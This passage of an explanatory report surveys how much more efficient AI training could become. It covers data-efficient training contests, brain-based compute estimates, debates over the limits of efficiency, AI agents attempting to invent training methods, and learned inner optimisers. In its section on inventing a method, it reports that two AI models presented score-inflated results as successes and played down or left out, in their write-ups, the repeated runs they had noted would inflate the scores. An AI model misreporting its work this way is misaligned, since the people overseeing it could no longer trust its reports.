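The largest gains come from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest that reverses the rules of the speedrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens and try to reach the lowest loss, and one track allows almost unlimited compute. By March 2026, a Q Labs ensemble had learned as much from the 100 million tokens as a standard model would from 1 billion, a tenfold gain.

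Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took this further in *q0* by collecting many models from each training run. They raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles, saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, and trained each copy partly to match the predictions of the one before. They then used text that none of the copies had trained on to choose how much weight to give each copy. With 256 passes through the data, the gain was about 12-fold, compared with tenfold for an ordinary ensemble with as many passes. With 960 passes, the gain rose only to 12.9-fold.

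The update rule contributed little to most of these gains:

| Source | Gain in data efficiency | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, single models | 2.1–2.3 | Stronger weight decay and larger models |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, ensembles | 3.75–5.2 | The same, plus ensembling |
| Q Labs, March 2026 | 10 | Ensembling, distillation, architecture and weight decay |
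| Mandal and colleagues | 12–12.9 | Many copies per run, distillation between copies |

The contests and papers used different baselines, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Weight decay is a borderline case because it is a term in AdamW's formula, but the first two rows come from changing its value while keeping the same rule. Q Labs found that Muon beat AdamW and SOAP on repeated data, and every Slowrun baseline benefits from using Muon. Later changes to the update rule mattered much less. In the contest's one-hour track, the loss fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months. A new variant of Muon accounted for 0.003 of that drop, and reshuffling the text before each pass accounted for 0.026.

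### Less data, more compute

Nearly all of these methods use extra compute to save data. Mandal and colleagues processed 25.6 billion tokens over 256 passes to match a standard model trained on about 1.2 billion. Even if the standard model were as large, their method would take at least 21 times as much training compute, and running the ensemble would also take more compute. On the Slowrun's unlimited track, the April 2026 record used four machines for 68 hours, which by Q Labs' figures is roughly 27,000 times the compute of a single pass with a small standard model.

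These results therefore show room to improve data efficiency, but not compute efficiency. Once fresh text runs out, however, a better training recipe can also save compute. Mandal and colleagues matched the 256-pass ensemble with 56 passes, a 4.6-fold reduction in training.

It's also unclear whether the gains would hold for the largest models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* fitted curves to runs with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that, as data increased, the loss fell at almost the same rate for every recipe. If that continued, the gain would stay at about fivefold at any scale. But Kimi K2 was trained on nearly 10,000 times as much text as the largest of those runs.

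### What the human example proves

People learn to reason and use language from a few hundred million words, with the help of their senses and a genome that would fit on a CD or two. Trillions of tokens are therefore not a physical requirement for those abilities. This holds even if evolution did some of the learning in advance, because whatever it supplied has to fit in the genome.

The human example doesn't show that gradient descent could learn from as few words. Neuroscientists don't know whether the brain's learning resembles gradient descent. If it does, the human figures are a realistic target for better training recipes. If the brain relies on something quite different, gradient-trained networks might always need more data. Experiments so far have reduced the data needed by about one order of magnitude, mostly on small models, while the word counts for humans and models differ by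 4.5 to 5.6 orders of magnitude. The example also doesn't show that learning from so few words would take little computation, since the brain may do far more computation per word than a language model does in training.

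## How many orders of magnitude remain before a limit?

People learn from far less data than AI systems do, and they may also use less computation. Several researchers have therefore used a human lifetime as a reference point for how efficient training could become. The most detailed estimate of this kind is that training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient, but most of those orders of magnitude come from guesses about how far a learning system could surpass the brain.

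### The computation in a human lifetime

The calculation starts with how much arithmetic a computer would need to do what a brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four methods of estimating this and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. One method adds up the brain's signals. For example, if 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons) each carry one signal a second, and a computer needs 10 operations to imitate each signal's effect, it needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in total. Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹.

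Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives the computation in a human upbringing:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* explains that Ajeya Cotra made this calculation in a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Carlsmith's plausible range gives a result of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. These amounts would probably be enough, but the true minimum could be much lower because a program doesn't have to work the way a brain does.

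The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's forecast puts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, far more than any AI training run has used. Cotra gave the lifetime figure only 5 per cent of the weight in the forecast. She also raised the median for an AI system to about 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

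### From an automated researcher to a human

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, measures headroom from a hypothetical future system that can do all the work of an AI company's research staff. The system replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI workers that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP and that, once trained, it uses each operation as efficiently as a human expert. Its training would then take four orders of magnitude more compute than a human upbringing (10²⁸ versus 10²⁴ FLOP). They widen this estimate to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

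Carlsmith's uncertainty about the brain is enough to produce the range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, even if the training run takes exactly 10²⁸ FLOP. Uncertainty about the training run should widen that range. For instance, if the first automated researcher needed only 10²⁷ FLOP, the central estimate would fall from 4 to 3.

### From a human to the limit

Human learning isn't the best possible either. Forethought lists seven ways to improve on it and guesses a range for each:

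| Source of improvement | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the brain's size | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| More relevant data | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Higher-quality data | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better learning rules | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |

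The first three rows concern data. A person who takes in one data point a second gets about 10⁹ of them in 30 years, which is very few for a brain with 10¹⁴ connections. Even machine learning experts spend only a small part of their lives studying the field, and most of what they study is worse than what an outstanding teacher could prepare.

The next three rows concern the brain's design. Its signals travel slowly, each synapse can respond only to nearby activity, and the brain can't reuse the same weights in several places, as a transformer does. People also vary a lot in ability, so a design that combined the most helpful genetic variants might outperform anyone alive. Evolution searches blindly, and the brain's learning rules have to fit in the genome, whereas an AI system could write far more complicated ones. The last row is about coordination: people have to coordinate through language,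 while copies of an AI system could exchange their internal activity directly.

Multiplying the low ends gives 10 × 3⁶, or 7,290, which is about 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high ends gives 9 × 10¹³, or about 14. Davidson and Houlden considered 14 extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the gap between the automated researcher and a human gives the final range:

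(2 to 6) + (4 to 10) = 6 to 16 orders of magnitude

The total is meant to measure how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute, which may differ from how far developers could cut the compute needed for a fixed ability. Forethought equates 6 to 16 orders of magnitude with 6 to 16 years of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gets a similar rate by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms. With algorithmic gains alone, at threefold a year, the same 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would take about 13 to 34 years.

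### Is the brain short of data?

The largest factor in the table comes from applying the Chinchilla results to brains. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter implies that a network with 10¹⁴ parameters should train on 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, two million times as many as a person gets. A smaller network with more data would use the same compute much better. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a network with the right balance of parameters and data would match the brain's loss with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute (the calculation is in an appendix to the Forethought paper).

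But with the Chinchilla paper's constants, the same formula implies that the network that matches the brain with the least compute has about 250 million parameters and trains on about 8 billion data points. A honeybee's brain has about a billion synapses, so this would be like giving a quarter of a bee's brain about 270 years of experience and expecting it to match a person. Those constants come from transformers that learned from text, and there is no good reason to think they apply to brains. Forethought calls the extrapolation naive, and its range for this factor goes down to 10.

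The brain may also need all those connections to learn from so little data. In the experiments on limited text, large models and ensembles learned the most from each token but used a lot of compute. If the brain also uses more computation to learn from less data, a smaller brain with more data would lose some of the efficiency that makes human learning a useful benchmark. The low end of 10 is therefore much easier to defend than the high end of 100,000.

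### Double counting and guesswork

Several of the other factors overlap. Choosing relevant data partly overlaps with improving data quality, and a developer who needs thousands of times more data can't keep only the best of it. Some of the variation between people may come from differences in their learning rules, which have a separate row. Coordination affects how well trained systems work together, so it arguably isn't a gain in training efficiency.

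Forethought corrects for overlap between the factors only at the top of the range, but overlap lowers both ends. If relevance, human variation and coordination added nothing to the other four factors, the lowest product would fall from 7,290 to 270, which is about 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The row on physical constraints counts advantages that AI systems already have. They share weights, and gradient descent isn't limited to nearby activity. By Forethought's figures, the automated researcher would still be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, even with both. These advantages would produce the extra gain only if someone could combine them with whatever makes the brain efficient.

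Adding up the low ends assumes that every factor is at the bottom of its range. If the seven factors were independent, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the median for their product would be about 9 orders of magnitude, and about 90 per cent of outcomes would fall between 6.6 and 11.2. But the guesses aren't independent, because anyone who is too optimistic about one factor is likely to be too optimistic about the others.

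Davidson has explained that the less tangible ranges came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, then asking others to review the results. This is a reasonable way to find improvements the authors might have missed, but a weak way to measure them because nobody has a record of similar guesses to check against.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the median date in Cotra's forecast now looks about 20 years too late, mainly because Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, while later estimates put the rate at about 200 per cent. Cotra had spent less time on the 30 per cent figure than on any other main input, and took it largely from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition.

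### The case for a wider range

Critics of the Forethought estimate argue that its range is far too narrow. They say that Davidson and Houlden give no reason why better data could help by a factor of 300 but not 3,000 or 3 million, and that the known laws of physics barely constrain the answer. Davidson replied that the list of possible improvements is still somewhat informative, since the search might have found no large ones, but he agreed that the range understates the uncertainty. Forethought's paper now states that some factors could plausibly exceed their upper estimates.

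The cut from 14 to 10 is also a judgement call. The paper originally gave the upper product as 12 and lowered it to 10. After a reader pointed out that the factors multiply to 14, Davidson corrected the product but kept the 10, which doubled the cut. Davidson later tried an upper end of 16, which would make the full range 6 to 22, and considered that reasonable but probably too high.

In an earlier Forethought note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reached a higher total. They guessed, before GPT-6 existed, that training it would take 10²⁹ FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than human learning takes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same comparison, on the condition that GPT-6 turns out to be as capable as a person. The earlier note then added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements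 beyond the brain, for a total of 9 to 17. The midpoint of that range is 13, compared with 11 for the later range. Half of the difference comes from choosing a different hypothetical system and half from lowering the cap.

Past progress doesn't settle which range is better. Forethought notes that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and that Epoch AI found no clear example of a much larger gain. This is some evidence against 10 or more orders of magnitude remaining. But it measures compute savings at a fixed and fairly low level of ability, and the gain in what a developer can achieve with fixed compute could be larger. Transistors improved more, falling in cost by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, but early transistors were crude, whereas the brain is the product of a very long search.

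### The case that the brain is already efficient

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jacob Cannell uses the length of that search to argue for much less headroom. He is replying to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an AI system could very quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky points out that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, and doubts that its software is even 1 per cent efficient.

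The physical limit is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Davidson and colleagues calculate that at this limit a computer without reversible logic could do about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about six orders of magnitude less. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the same gap.

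Cannell accepts that the gap exists but denies that engineers could close it without unacceptable trade-offs. If the brain handles 10¹⁴ signals a second on 10 watts, a millionfold saving would leave about one electronvolt per signal, which Cannell argues is too little for ordinary hardware to work reliably. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use less energy, but they would probably be much larger, slower or more prone to error. On this view the brain is on a Pareto frontier, meaning that no design could be better in one respect without being worse in another. This claim became the subject of a prize contest, and Gietelink Oldenziel calls it radical in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

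Cannell separately argues that software methods many orders of magnitude better than current ones are unlikely. Evolution has tried out neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and has found similar solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers, searching much faster, arrived at the same general method, approximate Bayesian inference with neural networks. A method better by many orders of magnitude would have to be fully general and run well on chips designed for neural networks, and both evolution and researchers would have to have missed it. Cannell also compares AI researchers to video-game programmers, who needed only a few years to get nearly all the performance they could out of each new console.

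Another of Cannell's essays, *Magna Alta Doctrina*, explains why both searches might converge. An ideal Bayesian learner would consider every program that could have produced the data, give shorter programs more weight, and discard those that predict wrongly. This takes time exponential in the length of the programs. In a layered network, many small programs share the same intermediate results, so the network can evaluate an exponentially large family of them with computation that grows only polynomially. Gradient descent acts as a rough Bayesian update, in which the current parameters summarise past evidence and each step adds a little more. Cannell concludes that any practical human-level AI will be built on something like deep learning.

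Cannell's estimates also suggest that the gap in compute between AI training and human learning is small. Cannell estimates that a human upbringing is equivalent to 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP on graphics chips, and that training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Energy and algorithms

The main reply to Cannell is that Landauer's limit concerns the energy used per operation, while the room for improvement in training depends on how many operations learning requires. Better software can't change how much energy a chip needs for each operation, and a brain that wasted no energy could still do a thousand times more operations than necessary. The thermodynamic argument therefore supports neither Cannell's view of software nor Yudkowsky's.

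A rough comparison of energy use can overstate the room for better algorithms, because part of the brain's advantage comes from its hardware. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts the electricity for training a leading language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5 megawatt-hours, or nearly 10,000 times less. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain gets 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more computation from each joule than current AI hardware does. Subtracting this from the total gap of about four orders of magnitude leaves only 0.5 to 2.5 for the training method, and even that depends on the uncertain estimate of the brain's FLOP per second.

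Cannell concedes that the argument about software is less quantitative than the one about hardware. One weakness of the software argument is that animals share many constraints, such as slow neurons, limited energy and short lives, so similar brains in distantly related species may show only what works best under those constraints. An AI system in a data centre operates under different constraints.

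Second, methods of the same general kind can differ enormously in efficiency. LSTMs and transformers both fit Cannell's description of approximate Bayesian inference, but in Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, their efficiency differs by orders of magnitude at large scales. So researchers could have settled on the right family of methods and still be several orders of magnitude from its most efficient member.

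Cannell's conclusion also concerns only a sudden jump of many orders of magnitude, within days or weeks, on existing hardware. Cannell expects some further software gains and considers a fast takeoff possible but unlikely. Someone could accept all of this and still expect training to become a thousand times more efficient over ten years.

### Different ceilings

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "limit" for different things. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists six ceilings that could stop AI progress:

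- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, and couldn't predict every chaotic system.
- **Intelligence per unit of resources.** This is the best that any algorithm and hardware could do with a given amount of matter and energy.
- **The hardware paradigm.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The algorithmic paradigm.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other method with the same compute.
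- **Training data.** Some skills depend on information that nobody has recorded.
- **Earlier limits.** Progress could stall sooner because of flaws in the AI system that starts the process.

Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is for intelligence per unit of resources on fixed hardware. It allows for any software, including programs with knowledge written in by hand. Yudkowsky's comparison with Landauer's limit is also about resources, but it allows the hardware to change. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve by about 2 orders of magnitude within the current hardware paradigm and about 6 in total before reaching Landauer's limit.

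Cannell's argument is mainly about the limit of the algorithmic paradigm. Cannell thinks no practical method will do much better than neural networks, which would make this limit nearly the same as the one set by resources. Forethought leaves room for a large gap between the two. Genewein and colleagues also refer to the paradigm when they write that current methods could reach their "natural" limits by the end of the decade, though they consider it equally possible that progress will continue without major obstacles.

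The data ceiling matters most for the largest row in Forethought's table. A learner benefits from thousands of times more experience than a person gets only if that experience exists and contains something new to learn. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate such experience by acting in simulations and in the real world. This is easier in fields like mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Ord notes that even unlimited effective compute might not produce skill in fields with no clear way to score the results, so a system's efficiency could have room to improve by many orders of magnitude even if some of its abilities have little.

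The total is therefore only a guess at the upper limit for gradient descent itself. Of the seven improvements on human learning, only more relevant data and higher-quality data clearly apply to networks trained the way they are today. Together they are worth a factor of 9 to 3,000, or about 1 to 3.5 orders of magnitude. Developers have already achieved some of that gain by filtering their data. The other improvements may require a different kind of learning.

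## Can AI systems design better training methods?

Much of the room for improvement in Forethought's estimate depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and AI systems might find some of them sooner than people would. Machines are already very good at tuning known training methods and fairly good at combining them. There is less evidence that they can invent new ones, and most of it comes from techniques older than today's language models.

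### Learned optimisers

An update rule turns gradients into parameter changes, so a neural network can serve as one. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues built an optimiser from a small LSTM that read one parameter's gradient at each step and output that parameter's next change. They had the LSTM train another network for a number of steps, then used gradient descent to adjust the LSTM's own weights to reduce the sum of that network's losses over those steps. The LSTM beat Adam and other hand-designed rules with tuned learning rates on the kinds of problem it was trained on, but it failed when the other network used a different activation function.

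Google's VeLO (2022) was an attempt to fix this with scale. Metz, Harrison and colleagues trained it on thousands of small tasks, using the equivalent of one of Google's TPU chips running for about 4,000 months. Gradients calculated through thousands of training steps are too erratic to use, so the team tried random changes to VeLO's weights and moved the weights towards the changes that worked best. They reported that untuned VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on about half of 83 test tasks.

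That lead disappeared in an independent test. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) ran VeLO on tasks from the AlgoPerf benchmark. It reduced the training loss no faster than competing optimisers, and people still needed to tune one of its settings for each problem.

### Searching through programs

Chen, Liang and colleagues at Google searched for an optimiser written as ordinary code, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). They started with a population of copies of AdamW. Their program repeatedly picked a good candidate, inserted, deleted or changed a line, and tested the result by training a small network. After the team removed the lines that made no difference, the winner was a short rule called Lion:

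*c* = β₁ × old *m* + (1 − β₁) × *g*

new *w* = *w* − η × sign(*c*) − η × λ × *w*

*m* = β₂ × old *m* + (1 − β₂) × *g*

As in AdamW, *g* is the gradient, *m* is a running average and η is the learning rate. The sign is +1 or −1, so each step moves every parameter by η, apart from weight decay. Lion saves memory by keeping only one running average. But when a gradient alternates between +1 and −1, AdamW barely moves the parameter, while Lion with its usual settings moves it back and forth by the full η.

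Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the compute for training some image classifiers by up to a factor of five. Wen and colleagues tested Lion and nine other alternatives to AdamW on language models, and none was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Lion might still do better on images, but the search had not found a rule that was several times faster in general.

Language models have since made program search more flexible, because they can propose sensible edits to long programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), Gemini models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. This made the multiplications 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent,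 a gain of about 0.004 orders of magnitude. The change makes the same arithmetic run faster on the chips but does not increase how much Gemini learns from each operation.

### A reinforcement learning rule

DeepMind had more success with a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. People usually decide what such a system should predict, such as its future score in a game, and how those predictions should change its behaviour. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), a separate neural network made those decisions. From a stretch of play, this network set targets for the game-playing system's actions and predictions, including some predictions whose meaning the researchers had not specified in advance. Gradient descent then moved the system towards those targets.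 The team trained many game-playing systems at once and adjusted the separate network to increase the rewards those systems earned.

The resulting rule beat all published rules on the 57 Atari games used in the search. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that were not used in the search. The search found the best version after about 600 million steps of play per game, roughly as much as three ordinary training runs.

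This is the strongest example of a machine inventing a training method that transfers to new tasks. Games suit this kind of search because they are cheap to simulate and give a clear score, while a full test of a method for training large language models can cost millions of dollars. The rule changes the targets, but a standard optimiser still updates the parameters by gradient descent.

### Rewriting the optimiser during training

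All of these methods fix the update rule before the run begins. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an AI agent in charge of the optimiser during training. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, monitors training and rewrites the code of the update rule for each group of parameters. It can respond to a sudden jump in the loss, or treat one part of the network differently if the gradients there start to oscillate. It doesn't learn from earlier runs, so it has to work well on its first attempt at each one.

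The researchers mostly tested the agent on setups for which nobody had tuned a training recipe. A public contest had produced many highly tuned recipes for a language model with 162 million parameters, so they took that model and changed the training text to Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz, or cut the batch size to a quarter. In each case the agent matched or beat the best of five contest recipes. On an image generator, it lowered a standard error score to 1.83, from 2.18 with the official AdamW recipe.

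A test on Amharic text helps to separate better tuning from better rules. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode a sentence, so lower is better:

| Training method | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Official recipe | 83.48 |
| Agent, starting from the official recipe | 81.11 |
| Official recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
| Agent, starting from that swept recipe | 80.73 |

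Trying several learning rates and keeping the best one improved results slightly more than the agent could alone. This sweep accounts for 2.59 of the 2.75 bits between the worst and best results, or 94 per cent. Once the learning rate was right, the agent's freedom to rewrite the whole rule added only 0.16 bits. But a sweep takes several training runs, and the agent got most of the benefit in one, which is a real saving for someone with a new kind of network and only enough money for a single run. These results are weak evidence about how far the best-tuned recipes are from a limit.

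### Tuning and combining known methods

Agents also do well when they can run many experiments and the goal is to improve a single number. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gave an agent 11,000 H100-hours to find the best mixture of training data for a model that handles images and text. The average score rose from 58.8 to 62.8 per cent. The company's researchers had used more than 200,000 H100-hours to develop the mixture that the agent beat, although the agent could build on their findings.

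Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents could change the optimiser, the schedules and the starting weights, but had no internet access. They began with a tuned recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. The next-best model, Claude Opus 5, closed 54 per cent in about three days.

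Most of the models had similar ideas, but the successful models tested them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments with new random seeds, retried rejected ideas after the training recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. Theory was a poor substitute for this testing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 found new constants for the Newton–Schulz step in Muon that brought the singular values much closer to 1 than the standard constants do, but the loss got slightly worse in actual training.

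None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Fable 5's improvement was a factor of 1.21, or 0.08 orders of magnitude, which is also small on the scale used for headroom. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents carried out about 10,000 runs and cut the number of steps by 2 per cent, from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930.

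### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to separate the skill of choosing experiments from the skill of coding them. The model being tested described each experiment in words and interpreted the result, while the same second model, Claude Opus 4.8, always wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks were new and unpublished, and included choosing training data and training small language models. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task became the human baseline.

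The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert's best score took 40 hours of experiments and a model matches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months on a scale where 0 is a naive solution and 1 is the expert's. The two trends can both hold because scores tend to flatten towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. A multiplier of 2.3 also measures how efficiently a model finds an improvement, not how large the available improvement is.

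Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how new they were, with another AI model searching the literature for earlier versions of each idea. They did the same for the human experts:

| Label | Meaning | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | An existing recipe with adjusted settings | 20% |
| Composed | A new combination of published parts | 72% |
| Modified | At least one published part has a changed structure | 8% |
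| Invented | At least one part has no precedent in the literature | 0% |

The models invented nothing either, even in another 1,600 or so experiments from the best runs, including failed ones. Stronger runs relied less on tuning. Most submissions with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most above it were composed. Changing the structure of a known part was rare in models before GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are good evidence that models now match or beat experts at combining known ideas on small problems. They can't show that models are worse than people at inventing, because the experts didn't invent anything in 40 GPU-hours.

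The tasks also have quick, reliable scores, which much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Claude was compared with could see their scores.

### Inventing a method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested invention directly by asking models to develop a new post-training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), shows a model feedback on its failed attempt, then trains its ordinary answers to be closer to the ones it gives with that feedback in view. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to come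 up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the one that scored best by chance. Correcting for both lowered the figure to 15 per cent, and the remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Epoch put Fable 5 at 2 per cent, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

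Both models presented these results as successes, although both had noted in their working notes that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. A developer who used such agents would have to check every claim by hand, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

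Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, but it built its method from a partial copy of SDPO and searched the starting code for that name. We therefore can't tell from its score whether it would have invented SDPO. The score is also a poor measure of progress since GPT-5.6 Sol, because remembering a solution is much easier than finding one. To test the newest models properly, Epoch would need a method published after their training data ends.

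The newer models' results are more useful as a test of execution. Even with the idea in memory, the models did not match the original paper, and Fable 5 also fell short when it was given the paper's text. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Some of the original shortfall may therefore come from difficulty in making ideas work, a skill closer to those that have been improving quickly.

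One paper is a small sample, and published methods are the ones that worked. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to invent something as good. But agents also did poorly in other tests. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent based on the older GPT-5 the data and baselines from five papers without their central methods. The agent beat the baselines in one of 15 runs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes two case studies in which agents had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The paper's original authors rejected the results both times. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day, often because of poor or artificial data, and stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

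Agents have done far better on a problem with an exact score. Anthropic asked nine of them to find ways for a strong model to learn from a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Those hours make the comparison favour the agents, but the difference is much larger than anything in the speedruns.

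### How much invention is needed

Invention may matter less for ordinary progress than people often assume. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sorted the 77 records in the original NanoGPT speedrun up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Over those records, training became 31 times faster. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6, or about 14 per cent of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. The four records credited partly to AI agents all used imported or adapted ideas, but so did many of the recent human records.

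Someone had to invent the imported techniques first, though. The speedrun also produced inventions of its own, including Muon, which is now widely used, but a contest on one small model can't show how useful an invention will be elsewhere. If the remaining orders of magnitude require a different kind of learning, tuning and combining existing methods won't reach them. Anthropic seems to see a similar limit. According to The Decoder, it believes Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

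AI models can invent algorithms in other fields. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A proof checker can confirm such a result with certainty for problems of any size, but researchers have to test a new training method in noisy, expensive runs, and success in a small run may not carry over to a large one.

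## Do trained networks already run learning algorithms inside themselves?

Gradient descent might produce a better learning method without anyone designing it, because it keeps changes that lower a network's loss, and one way to lower the loss is to become a system that learns. Language models already do something like this, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few film reviews labelled "foo" or "bar", a model can often label the next one correctly, although none of its parameters change. Researchers have shown that very small networks can do this by running a real learning algorithm, but it is much less clear how large language models do it.

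### What counts as an inner optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through parameter settings for a low loss. A bottle cap keeps water in reliably but doesn't qualify, because its designer did the searching. If gradient descent produces a network that runs its own search, that network is an inner optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. Good performance alone can't settle whether a network meets the definition, because the definition concerns what happens inside the network.

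The paper asks when training would favour such a network, and its main answer is when the task is diverse. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, but no network could store a good move for every chess position. A toy model makes this more precise. Suppose training can apply *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidate strategies, and the task has *N* kinds of situation that each need a different strategy. Building an inner search that supplies *x* bits in any situation costs *f*(*x*) bits, and training spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then gets

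(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 kinds of situation, the best *x* is 5, and almost all of the 1,002.5 bits come directly from training. With 100 kinds, the best *x* is 50, which is 40 per cent of the total of 125 bits. With 200 or more, the best split uses all of *P* for the inner search.

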